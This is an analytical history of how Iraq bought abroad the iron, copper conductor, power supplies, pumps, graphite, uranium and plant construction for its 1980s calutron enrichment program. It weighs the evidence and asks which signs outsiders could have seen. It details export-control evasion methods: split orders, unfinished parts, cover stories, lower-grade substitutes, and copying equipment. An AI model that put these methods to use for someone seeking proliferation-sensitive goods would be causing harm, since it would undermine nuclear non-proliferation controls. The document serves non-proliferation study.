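Iraq's calutron program began buying abroad in 1982, eight years before its engineers installed the first production machine at Tarmiya. Iraqi factories could then make little of the equipment, especially in quantity. The program wanted them to learn to build most of the major parts, so it imported a lot of ordinary factory equipment, such as lathes for heavy iron pieces, computer-controlled milling machines, large presses, furnaces and welding gear. No control list covered calutron equipment, but Jafar and his colleagues still followed careful procedures to avoid making suppliers suspicious, according to *EMIS Procurement*, a 2003 study in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks by Albright's institute in Washington.

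In the report on its eighth inspection, the IAEA (1991) called Iraq's procurement network "large, secure and highly successful". Other Iraqi state bodies acted as buyers and contractors for the program. They ordered some equipment directly from foreign manufacturers, some through foreign intermediaries, and some through both. Iraqi factories then finished some of the goods.

Inspectors had little help in working out how Iraq bought the parts. By November 1991 the Iraqis had removed most of the purchasing records, taken makers' name plates off the equipment and filed off serial numbers. Procurement data on one piece of equipment was painted over between the seventh inspection and the eighth. The inspectors therefore also went to the manufacturers. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, writes that over several years the IAEA obtained procurement information from Iraq and checked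 it against supplier, commercial and intelligence records. Iraq has described its buying methods in more detail than any other country that sought the bomb in secret.

The evidence has a bias that checking may not have removed. An Iraqi official told an inspector that Iraq did not want to reveal its procurement networks because it was using them again, according to a 1992 article by Albright and the journalist Mark Hibbs, summarised in CNS's *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a digest of press reports from an American research centre. Iraq had a reason to protect its suppliers, and the suppliers had obvious reasons to plead ignorance, so their agreement that a seller suspected nothing is weaker evidence than it seems.

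### Iron for the magnets

The magnets needed soft iron, which is nearly pure and easy to magnetise. An R120 magnet with its coil was about 5.5 metres across and weighed over 50 tons. Tarmiya's 90 machines required about 10,000 tonnes of iron, including the heavy return irons that carry the magnetic field back around the outside of the machines.

Iraq planned to cast the iron at the Nassr General Establishment, a large state engineering and arms enterprise. A foreign contractor built a foundry there in 1988, but the contract did not cover how to make iron of the required quality. The foundry first made suitable iron in June 1990, four months after engineers began installing separators at Tarmiya.

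Meanwhile, Iraq bought over 5,600 tonnes of iron from six European companies, including 3,600 tonnes for Tarmiya. It later declared that it had also cast about 2,000 tonnes for the plant at home and that Nassr was to supply the rest. The domestic figure is a little doubtful. If all of it came from Nassr after June 1990, the foundry must have made about 270 tonnes a month until the bombing, soon after it had mastered the material. The figure also matches the amount of imported iron not meant for Tarmiya, so the same iron may have been counted twice.

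The IAEA traced two of the orders to one large foundry in western Europe. The Iraqi State Electric Establishment ordered six pieces, which the foundry shipped directly to Iraq. At about the same time, a European company ordered 28 large iron pieces. Six had the same specifications as the Iraqi pieces, twelve were halves of the same shape, and the other ten were parts of the return irons. The foundry sent this second order to a German seaport, where it was redirected to Iraq.

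Inspectors judged that the six pieces, the six identical ones and the twelve halves were all partly machined cores for the R120 magnets. Counting two halves as one core, the foundry had supplied iron for 18 magnets, about a quarter of what 70 machines would need at one core each. Its managers gave the inspectors the drawing for the Iraqi order and said the European company, which turned out to be an intermediary, would have placed a larger order if they could have met its delivery schedule. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had probably also contracted with at least one other foundry. The IAEA did not name the foundry that supplied these cores, but in April 1992 Albright and Hibbs identified it as Voest-Alpine of Austria and said the second order had come through a German company.

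The iron pieces for the magnet poles left Europe in rough form. Al-Radwan, one of the two Iraqi factories that made most of the separator parts, cut them to their final shape, so the European foundry never saw a finished pole. The inspectors thought the foundry might have known Iraq was the customer, but that the unfinished iron gave "no clue" to its use. Their judgement is stronger evidence than a supplier's denial because they could compare the foundry's drawing with Iraqi drawings of the finished cores.

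Davis and Kay write that Iraq chose the rough specifications to avoid raising suspicion. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks says Iraq imported the parts to get around delays at home. The two explanations are compatible, since the late foundry explains why Iraq bought the iron abroad and the wish for secrecy explains why it bought the iron unfinished.

The secrecy continued inside Iraq. The director of the enterprise that ran al-Radwan told inspectors that people arrived with plans and materials, did not identify themselves, and took everything away when the work was done. Managers at other Iraqi firms gave similar accounts. All of them had an interest in claiming to know nothing, but the program hid its purpose from its suppliers and might well have hidden it from its machinists too.

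Three more foreign firms helped when Iraqi workshops fell behind. Metal Export of Poland did the rough machining on about 100 pieces that would hold coils and magnets, and China Wanbao Engineering supplied about 230 similar parts. Reno Beradi of Italy made about 2,100 pieces for the ion sources and the graphite collectors. The Italian order conflicts with Davis and Kay's statement that Iraqi factories made all the small components. It is also an exception to Iraq's practice of buying only parts whose shapes did not reveal their use, because ion sources and collectors are the parts most specific to a calutron. Individually, though, the pieces may have looked like ordinary machined parts.

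### Copper conductor

Iraq bought hollow copper conductor for the magnet coils from Outokumpu, a Finnish metals company. The coils carry so much current that cooling water has to run through the middle of the wire. Iraq received about 800 tonnes between 1983 and 1990. It had ordered 600 tonnes for the production machines, the R120s and R60s, and had received about 540, almost enough for Tarmiya, when the United Nations embargo stopped deliveries in August 1990.

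Iraq had not learned to make this conductor by 1991 and bought all of it from one supplier, Outokumpu. Iraqi officials later said that the orders had worried them because the product was so specialised. As far as they could tell, the company never expressed any suspicion, though its staff may have had doubts they kept to themselves.

Iraq also needed machines to wind the conductor into coils. In September 1991, the New York Times article *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* listed foreign-made coil winders among the equipment that inspectors knew about or had heard of but had not yet found.

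### Power supplies and the Voltronics sale

Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 power supplies, many of them specialised high-voltage units. Few companies made these, and senior Iraqi officials said they feared that a large order, even one spread over several makers, would alarm the suppliers' governments. They decided to use cover stories to buy a small number of units and then copy them.

Iraq bought about 40 high-voltage supplies for the R120s from seven firms: Bruker and Heinzinger in Germany, Danfysik in Denmark, OCEM in Italy, and Universal Voltronics, ELMA and Hipotronics in the United States. That averages about six per firm, and less than 3% of what the plant needed.

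In December 1988, for example, Universal Voltronics agreed to sell six power supplies to Iraq's General Directorate for Industrial Supply, nominally part of the Ministry of Industry. A Dr. Farouk, who said he was its director general, acted for the buyer. The contract, worth about $1 million, also covered spare-parts kits, other electrical components and two weeks of training for up to three Iraqi engineers. The Rasheed Bank of Baghdad paid through Irving Trust in New York with an irrevocable letter of credit, a bank's binding promise to pay once the seller has met the agreed terms. Voltronics apparently delivered all six units in 1989.

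The directorate supplied an official letter certifying that the equipment would be used to develop radio-frequency generators and radio-frequency heating equipment, and to test components at high voltage. Voltronics accepted these ordinary industrial uses as consistent with the units' general specifications.

But five of the six units also had the voltage stability that a calutron requires. The accelerating voltage sets the energy of the ions, and the radius of their path grows with the square root of the voltage. A 1% change in voltage therefore changes the radius by 0.5% and shifts the beam at the collector by twice that, or 1% of the radius. In an R120 the shift is 1.2 cm, and the gap between the two beams is only about 1.5 cm. If the voltage fell by 1%, most of the uranium-238 beam would land where the uranium-235 should.

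Iraqi engineers copied the Voltronics units, which a senior official in the program called "very useful ones". When inspectors asked whether Iraq could make power supplies from scratch, Jafar replied that it "needed a large scratch", meaning that most of the components in the copies still had to come from abroad. These parts, including the critical vacuum tubes, were cheap and easy to get. When a part was hard to find, the engineers redesigned the copy to use a simpler one.

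The officials said they copied the units for secrecy, but money may have mattered too. At the Voltronics price of roughly $170,000 a unit, 1,500 units would have cost about $250 million, more than Iraq had committed to Tarmiya's buildings, chemical works and power supply combined. The actual cost would have been lower, since the price included training and spares and many of the units would have been smaller.

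The terms of this sale, including the names of the banks, appear to come from the contract documents. The account of what happened to the units in Iraq relies on statements by Iraqi officials.

### Pumps and graphite

Calutrons use diffusion pumps, in which jets of hot vapour sweep the remaining gas out of the tank. Iraqi experts said they could have made these pumps themselves. Iraq instead bought all of them from Leybold-Heraeus in Germany, Balzers in Switzerland and Osaka in Japan, because officials thought they could get enough for Tarmiya without arousing suspicion.

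The pumps also needed liquid nitrogen. Iraq built a plant to produce it in 1988 and 1989, about six kilometres west of Tarmiya, with a foreign firm's help. Inspectors learned of the plant, called Al Amil, from captured documents and visited it at short notice on 17 November 1991. They found a small, well-run facility that had gained other customers after the bombing of Tarmiya and was planning to expand.

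The collectors needed considerable amounts of graphite, which Iraq bought from Le Carbone in France and from David Hart and Berrow Hill in Britain. Nuclear-grade graphite required an export permit, so Iraq bought the next best grade. The lower purity probably mattered little. Reactors need extremely pure graphite because impurities absorb neutrons, but calutrons don't use neutrons. Iraq tried to make its own graphite in 1988 with poor results, and gave up in 1989 because it was having no trouble buying it. However, the inspectors who assessed Tarmiya in 1991 counted graphite among the plant's temporary problems, so Iraq may have had more trouble getting it than its officials later remembered.

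### Uranium

Iraq could not disguise uranium as an ordinary industrial material, but it did not need a cover story to buy natural uranium, because it had a declared nuclear research program and the full accounting rules of safeguards did not apply to ore concentrate. It bought concentrate containing about 200 tonnes of uranium from Niger and 213 tonnes from Portugal. When inspectors weighed the Portuguese drums in 1991, all but one damaged drum matched the shipper's list. However, someone had painted 100 of the drums and erased their identification numbers, and Iraq did not adequately explain why.

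Iraq also bought 27 tonnes of uranium dioxide from Brazil and broke its NPT obligations by not reporting it to the IAEA. Its chemists used some of the material to make uranium tetrachloride, the feed for the calutrons.

By Iraq's own account, it asked Brazil for about five tonnes of low-enriched uranium in December 1989 or January 1990, and Brazil refused. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks finds the refusal believable because Brazil was then in political transition and trying to improve its reputation. Iraq also said it had once planned to use Brazil as an agent to buy the material elsewhere, most likely from China, but never carried out the plan. The study is more sceptical about that claim, and about whether Iraq had made other attempts before late 1989.

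### How a Yugoslav firm built Tarmiya

The largest foreign contract was for the plant itself. The Aqba bin Nafi State Establishment, which ran al-Radwan and al-Ameer, hired the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement (FDSP) to build it. FDSP was a Yugoslav state company that specialised in factories for military industries. Albright dates the contract to 1987, but his institute's later study dates it to 1986 and the work, known as Project 946, to September 1986 through September 1990. FDSP subcontracted the electrical work to another Yugoslav firm, EMO-Ohrid. At Aqba bin Nafi's request, FDSP also ordered some of the most modern equipment from Western Europe, and Siemens became a major supplier.

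The Iraqis told FDSP that the site would make heavy military equipment in large workshops, with heavy machine tools that used a great deal of electricity. This explained the size of the buildings, the enormous power supply and the secrecy. FDSP's engineers drew the plans at Aqba bin Nafi's headquarters, under Iraqi direction, and the drawings never left the building. If a Yugoslav asked what a hall was for, an Iraqi would call it a "technological hall" or something equally vague. According to Iraqi officials, few asked. The company had often worked for Iraq's military industries and seemed to have a policy of not asking.

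At first the calutron program hid its involvement by posting one of its engineers to Aqba bin Nafi, where he worked through a senior engineer who dealt with FDSP. The Yugoslavs noticed that the senior engineer often needed someone else's advice before he could settle a technical question. They correctly concluded that another organisation was behind the project and supplying the technology, but they guessed that it was a Western European company. Later, to speed up decisions, the program's engineer posed as Aqba bin Nafi's newly appointed supervisor and dealt with FDSP directly.

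The builders handed over the site in groups of finished buildings and could not re-enter a group afterward, so their staff never saw a separator. Almost all the buildings were complete by September 1990, when the embargo ended the contract.

Much of this account comes from Iraqi officials, who said the contractor asked no questions. The detail about the wrong guess is more persuasive, because it shows that the Yugoslavs were paying attention and that Iraq's concealment partly failed. FDSP knew it had not been told everything, but it was wrong about what was missing.

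### The purchases side by side

The table covers the parts and the buildings. A dash means that neither the IAEA's report nor the 2003 study names the buyer or the use.

| Goods | Supplier | Quantity | Buyer of record | Stated use | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft iron | Six European firms, probably including Voest-Alpine | Over 5,600 tonnes | State Electric Establishment for 6 pieces, a European intermediary for 28 | – | Foundry's drawing and statements for the two orders |
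| Rough parts to hold coils and magnets | Metal Export (Poland), China Wanbao Engineering | About 100 and 230 pieces | – | – | 2003 study |
| Ion source and collector pieces | Reno Beradi (Italy) | About 2,100 | – | – | 2003 study |
| Hollow copper conductor | Outokumpu (Finland) | About 800 tonnes, including 540 of the 600 ordered for production machines | – | – | 2003 study, with Iraqi officials on the supplier's attitude |
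| High-voltage power supplies | Seven firms in four countries | About 40, of almost 1,500 power supplies needed | General Directorate for Industrial Supply, for six units | Radio-frequency equipment and high-voltage testing, for the same six | End-use letter and contract terms; Iraqi officials on the copying |
| Diffusion pumps | Leybold-Heraeus, Balzers, Osaka | All that Tarmiya needed | – | – | Iraqi experts |
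| Graphite | Le Carbone, David Hart, Berrow Hill | – | – | – | 2003 study |
| Tarmiya's buildings | FDSP, with EMO-Ohrid and Siemens | Over $100 million | Aqba bin Nafi State Establishment | Factory for heavy military equipment | Largely Iraqi officials |

Evidence from suppliers is strongest for the two foundry orders and the Voltronics contract. The IAEA checked Iraq's declarations against outside records, but the published accounts do not show which of the other figures matched.

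### The methods of concealment

Iraq hid the user of the parts by ordering them through other state bodies. Its Atomic Energy Commission was an obvious name to watch, while an electrical enterprise or an industrial supply office had ordinary reasons to order iron and power supplies. The method relied on buyers that did other, real work. Before the war, Aqba bin Nafi assembled machine tools under licence from a Western European company, maintained T-72 tanks and made parts for hydroelectric power stations, so a supplier that made inquiries would have found a busy engineering group. However, *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study of American export licences by the Wisconsin Project, a non-proliferation research group, records that the commission bought a $2.8 million computer from the United States in its own name.

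Iraq hid the scale of the program by splitting its orders. It bought power supplies in small batches from seven firms under four different governments, and divided the iron among six companies. But the two orders for identical iron pieces ended up at the same foundry, whose managers could have compared the drawings. Iraq did not split the copper order, which worried its officials.

Iraq bought unfinished goods, which hid the final shape that distinguishes a calutron magnet from any other large block of iron. It then had to spend time and effort finishing every piece itself.

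An order for 1,500 high-voltage supplies would have stood out in a small market. Iraq copied the supplies instead, and its many orders for tubes and other electrical parts did not stand out. Jafar admitted that copying did not make Iraq independent of imports, and in 1990 the program still needed foreign goods to continue.

Iraq avoided the licensing system altogether by accepting lower grades. This worked for graphite because the controlled property did not matter in a calutron. Iraq similarly substituted simpler parts in the power supplies, but did so to get around shortages.

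Most of these methods also needed a cover story, and the best stories were close to the truth. The Voltronics units could have driven radio-frequency equipment, and Tarmiya really was a secret state factory that needed a huge amount of power.

In August 1987 Khidhir Hamza, then head of the program's bomb-design work, took a team to Germany to buy a foundry for casting uranium. Two of his aides told Degussa and Leybold that it would process tungsten. According to Hamza, the companies' representatives said openly that they knew the equipment was not for peaceful purposes, and helped find cover stories for some of it. They offered the foundry for about $120 million. Reviewers in Baghdad called the project "another Osirak" because German staff would have to visit the site, which would reveal its location. Iraq turned the offer down and, after 1989, used the German bid as a guide for buying the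 equipment piece by piece from several countries. Albright's account of this relies on Hamza alone, and the companies had good reason to remember it differently. It suggests that Iraqi leaders accepted a slower program to avoid a supplier that knew the equipment's purpose.

### Did the parts come through front companies?

Iraq is often said to have bought its calutron parts through front companies, which are firms set up or taken over to buy goods for a hidden user. Iraq certainly had such firms. The best known belonged to a network described by exportcontrols.info, a website of procurement studies. The network centred on the Al Arabi Trading Company in Baghdad, which passed for a private business but made purchases for the state. Al Arabi reportedly owned Meed International in Britain, and it came to control the British toolmaker Matrix Churchill through the Technology and Development Group.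 In July 1987 it secretly bought half of H+H Metalform, a German engineering firm with seven employees.

These companies mainly served other programs, and none of the deals described here was for calutron parts. H+H sold Iraq machines for making missile tubes, and its most important nuclear contribution was to introduce Iraq to German centrifuge experts, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. Matrix Churchill and its owners supplied machine tools to the arms industry and parts to the centrifuge program. A sister company of Meed spent about £1.25 million on 75 items for work on gaseous diffusion and an early type of centrifuge. That purchase was the most closely related to the calutron program, because Iraq had wanted to use diffusion to make enriched feed for the calutrons.

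The documented buyers of calutron goods were mostly Iraqi state establishments: the State Electric Establishment for the first iron order, the General Directorate for Industrial Supply for the Voltronics units and Aqba bin Nafi for the plant. The idea that they were front companies may come partly from loose wording. The Wisconsin Project, for example, calls the buyers for Iraq's weapons sites, Nassr among them, "front companies". Nassr did buy goods for hidden users, but it was a large, openly state-run manufacturing enterprise, so an exporter checking a register of Iraqi firms for suspicious newcomers would not have flagged it.

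The directorate that signed the Voltronics contract is a less certain case. Little is known about it beyond its name, its supposed ministry and Dr. Farouk, who confirmed his own title. Al Arabi's managing director was called Farouk Taha, but Farouk is a common name and neither study connects the two men. If they were the same person, the sale would belong at least partly to the front-company network.

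No buyer is on record for the copper, the pumps or the graphite. In the foundry case, only six of the 34 pieces went out under an Iraqi name. The other 28 went through the European company, which wanted to order more than the foundry could deliver in time. The IAEA called that company an intermediary and did not say that Iraq owned it. If Iraq ordered from the other foundries in the same way, most of the imported iron may have come through intermediaries.

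## What signs could outsiders have seen?

Iraq hid the purpose of its orders from most suppliers, but before 1991, physicists in Geneva, analysts in Washington, builders from Yugoslavia and a metals company in Finland each had some evidence related to the calutron program. The earliest evidence dates from the spring of 1979, more than two years before Iraq formally chose the method.

### The visit to CERN

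That spring an Iraqi engineer visited Klaus Freudenreich, a CERN physicist in charge of a magnet in NA10, an experiment that measured pairs of muons. The engineer said that Jafar had sent him. Freudenreich and Jafar had worked together on an experiment at CERN and published the results in 1975. The engineer wanted to know everything about the magnet, including how CERN had built it.

He said he was interested in using such a magnet to store energy. This was odd, because energy storage calls for superconducting coils, which carry current without losses, and the NA10 magnet had ordinary ones. Freudenreich discussed the contradiction with André Gsponer, a young colleague who ran the experiment's data system.

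Gsponer had been reading about the military uses of accelerators for about a year and knew that Oak Ridge had saved steel by arranging its magnets and vacuum tanks in loops. He reasoned that taking this idea to its limit would produce a magnet shaped like a sliced orange, with steel wedges separated by gaps and a calutron tank in each gap. The NA10 magnet, about four metres across with six gaps, had exactly this shape. He concluded that the engineer most probably wanted a magnet for separating uranium, and that Iraq might already be comparing designs for an industrial plant.

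In the collection by Erkman and colleagues, Gsponer and Jean-Pierre Hurni go further and argue that Iraq could only have known about such a magnet after thoroughly studying calutron theory and magnet construction. This is the weakest step in the argument, because Jafar had friends at CERN who could have told him about the magnet.

Freudenreich did not consider the visit important. He said in 1995 that the engineer had received only information available in the scientific literature and, as far as he knew, had not seen the engineering drawings. Iraq's later machines also don't settle whether the engineer learned more, because Jafar chose a different magnet. The NA10 design was hard to build because workers had to wrap the coils around the steel after assembling the steel.

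The accounts also differ on how often the Iraqis came. The first newspaper report, in 1995, described one engineer and one visit. In *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), Gsponer wrote that Iraqi engineers had approached Freudenreich repeatedly in early 1979.

### The draft that named Iraq

Gsponer left CERN in 1980 to direct a new peace research institute in Geneva. He wrote a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, to be held in the city that August, on how accelerators and fusion research could help states build nuclear weapons. In a draft dated 16 July 1980, he described electromagnetic separation as expensive but within reach of many countries, and wrote that a plant would be very difficult to conceal. As an example of the method's appeal, he noted that Iraq "recently showed strong interest in the technology of large magnets".

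The delegates never read that sentence, because Gsponer cut the whole chapter on enrichment after several scientists and disarmament researchers had commented on the draft. He wanted a shorter paper on a narrower subject, and he was afraid for himself and his former colleagues. In April 1979 Israeli agents had blown up two reactor cores near Toulon that were about to be shipped to Iraq, and in June 1980 an Egyptian chemist working for Iraq died violently in France. Three journals rejected even the shorter version.

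The draft is the best evidence that Gsponer's suspicion was not hindsight, since he wrote it eleven years before inspectors found the calutrons. The evidence is modest, however, because the draft mentions Iraq in only one sentence, which refers to magnets in general, and only a few people read it. In his later publications of the 1980s, Gsponer warned about new enrichment methods but did not name Iraq. By 1990 he doubted his conclusion and assumed that the world would long since have known if Iraq had made much progress.

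### The objections from CERN

The science journalist Suren Erkman made Gsponer's story public in the *Journal de Genève* in April 1995. Five people connected with CERN wrote to object. The physicist Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate, wrote that Gsponer had become "psychopathic on the issue of alleged military involvements of CERN" and that his stories were "pure invention". He also maintained that Jafar had no Iraqi military motives or connections during his years at CERN. CERN's director general, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, replied more calmly, in a letter that Gsponer describes as an attempt to dismiss CERN's responsibility.

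Gsponer overreached in his 2001 answer to Steinberger. He wrote that everyone on Jafar's experiment had known that two of its members were high-ranking officers, one Israeli and one Iraqi. But in 1995 he and Hurni had called Jafar only an officer, and said that nothing followed from this because military service was compulsory in both countries. Gsponer also claimed in his answer that Jafar had worked on the weapons program throughout his time at CERN, though he and Hurni had said in the earlier paper that they knew nothing about any such connection.

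Steinberger was probably right that nobody had shown that Jafar was an agent in the early 1970s, but this doesn't explain what an engineer wanted in 1979. Freudenreich confirmed the visit, and Steinberger does not deny it in the passages Gsponer quotes from his letter.

### How early did Iraq begin?

Khidhir Hamza, the former Iraqi official, later gave Gsponer some support. In a May 1999 interview with Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), he said that Iraq had looked abroad in the 1970s for computer programs to design calutron magnets. Gsponer quotes the interview from ISIS's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*. Hamza said that Jafar had brought home "the entire CERN library" of such programs in 1974. Iraqi staff later fetched more tapes from CERN, and Hamza joined an international program library in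 Belfast for a couple of thousand dollars a year. The programs ran on a different make of computer, so the Iraqis had to adapt them.

Iraq also bought design work from a Swedish company and a German company that had designed magnets for CERN. Hamza recalled Jafar saying that the two contracts together would produce a calutron magnet but that neither would alone. If Hamza's account is accurate, Iraq was splitting its design work between foreign firms, as it later did with its orders for iron and power supplies.

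Hamza's account, the visit and Albright's finding that related work began in the 1970s are all consistent with a small group studying calutrons. They don't prove that Iraq had a calutron program in 1979, because magnet programs also serve accelerator physics and Hamza was recalling events some twenty years later. An observer in 1979 could have found at most a research interest, because there was no plant.

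A smaller sign came in 1982, when the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson brought home a request from Jafar to borrow separated isotopes of rare-earth elements from Oak Ridge for neutron experiments. Wilson saw no possible use for them in a bomb program. He also pointed out that the lender could have sent along a scientist who reported to an intelligence agency. The US government refused the loan because, according to Wilson, no official wanted to appear to help the Iraqis.

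Gsponer interprets the request as an attempt to contact the laboratory that still ran wartime calutrons. This is possible, but Oak Ridge was also an obvious place for a neutron physicist to ask for separated isotopes. Because of the refusal, the United States lost a chance to put an observer beside Jafar as his calutron work was beginning.

### What American analysts had considered

In the late 1970s, before Iraq built any calutrons, unpublished American studies concluded that the technology was mature enough for a country with a secret weapons program to use it to turn low-enriched uranium (LEU) into highly enriched uranium (HEU). Two papers, by Paul Persiani of Argonne National Laboratory and Robert Mozley of Stanford University, referred to these studies, but Gsponer missed the papers and learned of them in 1995 and 1996.

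The idea closely matched Iraq's later plan to feed LEU to the calutrons at Tarmiya, but the evidence is second-hand. Persiani and Mozley published only after the Gulf War, when the importance of calutrons was obvious, and Gsponer does not report who had read the original studies. The studies concerned what a state could do and were not evidence about Iraq, but an analyst could have learned from them which purchases to look for.

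In a 1983 review of enrichment and proliferation, A. S. Krass and others described the calutron as "no longer a viable process" for producing enriched uranium. Erkman and colleagues call the review excellent.

A few months after the CERN visit, American intelligence agencies assessed Iraq's options in a joint memorandum, *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (CIA, October 1979). They had no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to build a bomb, but believed it was putting itself in a position to do so. Their summary named four ways Iraq could get bomb material: diverting French reactor fuel, making the material in Iraq, taking plutonium from a power program, or buying it abroad. For production in Iraq, the analysts considered a production reactor and a centrifuge plant, and thought Iraq very unlikely to build either before the late 1980s. The summary did not mention electromagnetic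 separation.

The same analysts expected Iraq to prefer a covert program that could produce several warheads before anyone uncovered it. They also had a report that Iraq planned to send scientists to the West, posing as refugees from political pressure, to work at nuclear facilities and research centres and return once they had enough experience. An analyst with this report might have taken an interest in an Iraqi engineer asking about magnets at CERN, if anyone had passed on Gsponer's suspicion.

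### What Tarmiya looked like from outside

Iraq created much larger signs when it began to build its production plant in the late 1980s. The main process hall at Tarmiya measured about 80 by 120 metres. According to Davis and Kay, two buildings beside it held 132 one-megawatt transformers, which fed switchgear in the hall. A smaller process hall had another 25 transformers of one to two megawatts each. Together the transformers could handle 157 to 182 megawatts, consistent with the 175-megawatt substation that supplied them.

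The main hall's power supply was about 14 kilowatts per square metre of floor. The Iraqis had told their Yugoslav contractors that the power was for heavy machine tools, but even a very large lathe draws a few hundred kilowatts at most. A smelter or an electric steelworks can use as much power as Tarmiya, but would normally take it through a few large transformers. Tarmiya's 132 transformers of equal size suggested many similar machines, each with its own large supply. The power could also have been for a gaseous diffusion plant, but not for centrifuges.

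A photograph from above would have shown little of the plant's electrical supply. The transformers stood indoors, behind a long row of doors. A 30-kilovolt underground line brought power from a major substation several kilometres away, and cables on the site also ran underground. Albright writes that Iraq buried the lines to conceal how much electricity the plant consumed. The other large buildings were chemical works with air filters that could stop fine particles from escaping, but a photograph could not have shown the equipment inside them.

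Tarmiya also lacked the fences and air defences that usually mark an important military site. Inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, which protected the site without these visible signs.

Measuring the plant's electricity use would not have helped much before the war. If the 70 separators had shared the 132 megawatts equally, the eight that were running in 1990 would have drawn about 15 megawatts, less than a tenth of what the substation could deliver.

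The plant at Ash Sharqat was a copy of the one at Tarmiya, with nearly the same buildings in nearly the same arrangement. This was perhaps the best clue in satellite images, because two such complexes far apart are harder to explain as ordinary factories than one. But an analyst would have had to notice both sites and compare them.

It is not clear whether American satellites photographed Tarmiya before the war. Davis and Kay report that it was identified during the war as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory, which suggests that analysts could see the buildings but could not tell what they were for. The clearest record of earlier knowledge is the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991). It does not mention Tarmiya among the known nuclear locations in Iraq in 1989 and 1990, and lists only the Tuwaitha research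 centre and a phosphate mine at Al Qaim that also yielded uranium.

American planners also misidentified a site at Furat, near Baghdad, where Iraq was making centrifuges. They thought it was "a general industrial facility" and did not bomb it, a Pentagon spokesman told reporters (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha to check its two reactors, and the calutron prototypes were running on the same site from 1987. The inspectors had no overhead pictures to help them decide which other buildings to ask about. According to *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, the agency's advisers did not recommend that it look into buying satellite photographs until 1993 and 1994.

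### Warnings about Iraqi purchases

In the second half of the 1980s, American officials received several warnings about Iraq's purchasing. In November 1986 the Pentagon wrote to the Commerce Department, which issued most export licences, to say that a large Iraqi site called Sa'ad 16 was developing missiles. According to the Wisconsin Project, intelligence officers were briefing other agencies on Iraq's network of buyers by 1987. Early in 1989 the CIA called the export agencies to a special meeting on Iraq, and Commerce declined to attend because its "judgment might be contaminated".

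Intelligence agencies warned senior officials in June 1989 that the machine-tool firm Matrix Churchill was part of Iraq's procurement network, the Los Angeles Times later reported. By then American analysts presumed that Iraq wanted nuclear explosives because, according to FAS's *Early Western Assessments*, it was acquiring nuclear-related equipment and materials without regard for immediate need and using front companies for at least some purchases. In November 1989 the American agencies jointly projected in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq would have a nuclear device in the mid-to-late 1990s, assuming it received foreign technical help.

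In 1989 a New Jersey company worried that a furnace it was selling to Iraq could help a nuclear weapons program. The Wisconsin Project found that Commerce Department officials told the company it did not need a licence. In early 1990 investigators stopped Iraqi attempts to buy centrifuge parts from German and Swiss firms, and a sting at London's Heathrow airport caught Iraq trying to obtain capacitors suited to firing nuclear detonators.

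These warnings were good evidence that Iraq wanted a bomb. But the purchases behind them were for missiles, centrifuges or the bomb itself, and an analyst who followed them would have looked harder at those programs. The state enterprise Nassr, for example, was building a foundry to cast calutron iron, but American officials had more reason to notice its work on Scud missiles. In December 1987 a German company applied for American licences to sell Nassr machine tools and lasers, and the declared uses included rocket casings.

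### How much each supplier could see

A seller sees its own orders, and Iraq's method of buying kept most of those small. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 power supplies. Universal Voltronics sold six, and all seven foreign firms together sold about 40:

6 / 1,500 = 0.4%

40 / 1,500 = 2.7%

These shares are approximate because the 1,500 included several types of supply, while the 40 were all high-voltage units for the first-stage machines. If each of the 280 ion sources in those machines needed one such unit, Voltronics would have supplied about 2% of them and the seven firms together 14%. Even on that assumption, a government that collected every foreign sales record would have found only about as many units as a modest laboratory or factory might order.

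Pooling records would have worked better for iron. Six European companies supplied 3,600 tonnes for Tarmiya, 36% of the 10,000 tonnes it needed. One foundry cast the cores of 18 magnets, though the pieces were unfinished and a European company had ordered most of them.

The copper orders could be spotted without combining information from several suppliers, because Outokumpu was Iraq's only supplier of hollow conductor. It delivered about 540 of the 600 tonnes that Iraq ordered for its 90 production machines. The company did not know the number of machines, but it knew that one customer in a country with little heavy electrical industry kept ordering water-cooled conductor by the hundred tonnes. That is a strong sign of large electromagnets, though generators and electric furnaces use similar material.

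The Yugoslav builders saw all of Tarmiya's buildings and its electrical system, but none of the machines. Davis and Kay leave open whether Iraq's industrial-scale purchases should have alerted intelligence agencies. Foreign sales records never showed power supplies in such quantities, but one company's order book was enough to reveal the scale of the copper purchases.

### Which signs pointed to calutrons?

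Some signs had more innocent explanations than others. The ranking below is a judgement of how directly each sign pointed to calutrons, starting with the most direct. It does not measure how much each sign proved, so a single conversation can rank above hundreds of tonnes of copper.

| Sign | Who could see it, and when | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the NA10 magnet | CERN physicists, 1979 | Accelerator research, technical curiosity |
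| Tarmiya's power supply together with its chemical works | Yugoslav contractors, late 1980s | Gaseous diffusion, a secret arms factory |
| About 800 tonnes of hollow copper conductor | Outokumpu, 1983 to 1990 | Generators, furnaces, research magnets |
| Iron for 18 magnet cores | A European foundry, by 1990 | Many kinds of heavy machinery |
| About 2,100 ion source and collector pieces | Reno Beradi, before 1991 | Ordinary machined parts |
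| Six stable high-voltage power supplies | Universal Voltronics, 1988 and 1989 | Radio-frequency equipment and testing |
| Two matching industrial sites | Satellite analysts, about 1990 | State factories built to one plan |
| Pumps and graphite | Several European and Japanese firms, 1980s | Almost any vacuum or metal plant |
| General warnings about Iraqi buying | US agencies, 1986 to 1990 | Missiles, centrifuges, bomb components |

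The CERN visit comes first because it led a physicist to the right method, though he had little to go on and Iraq had not yet decided to build anything. The warnings come last because, although they rested on much more evidence, officials could learn from them what Iraq wanted but not how it would enrich uranium.

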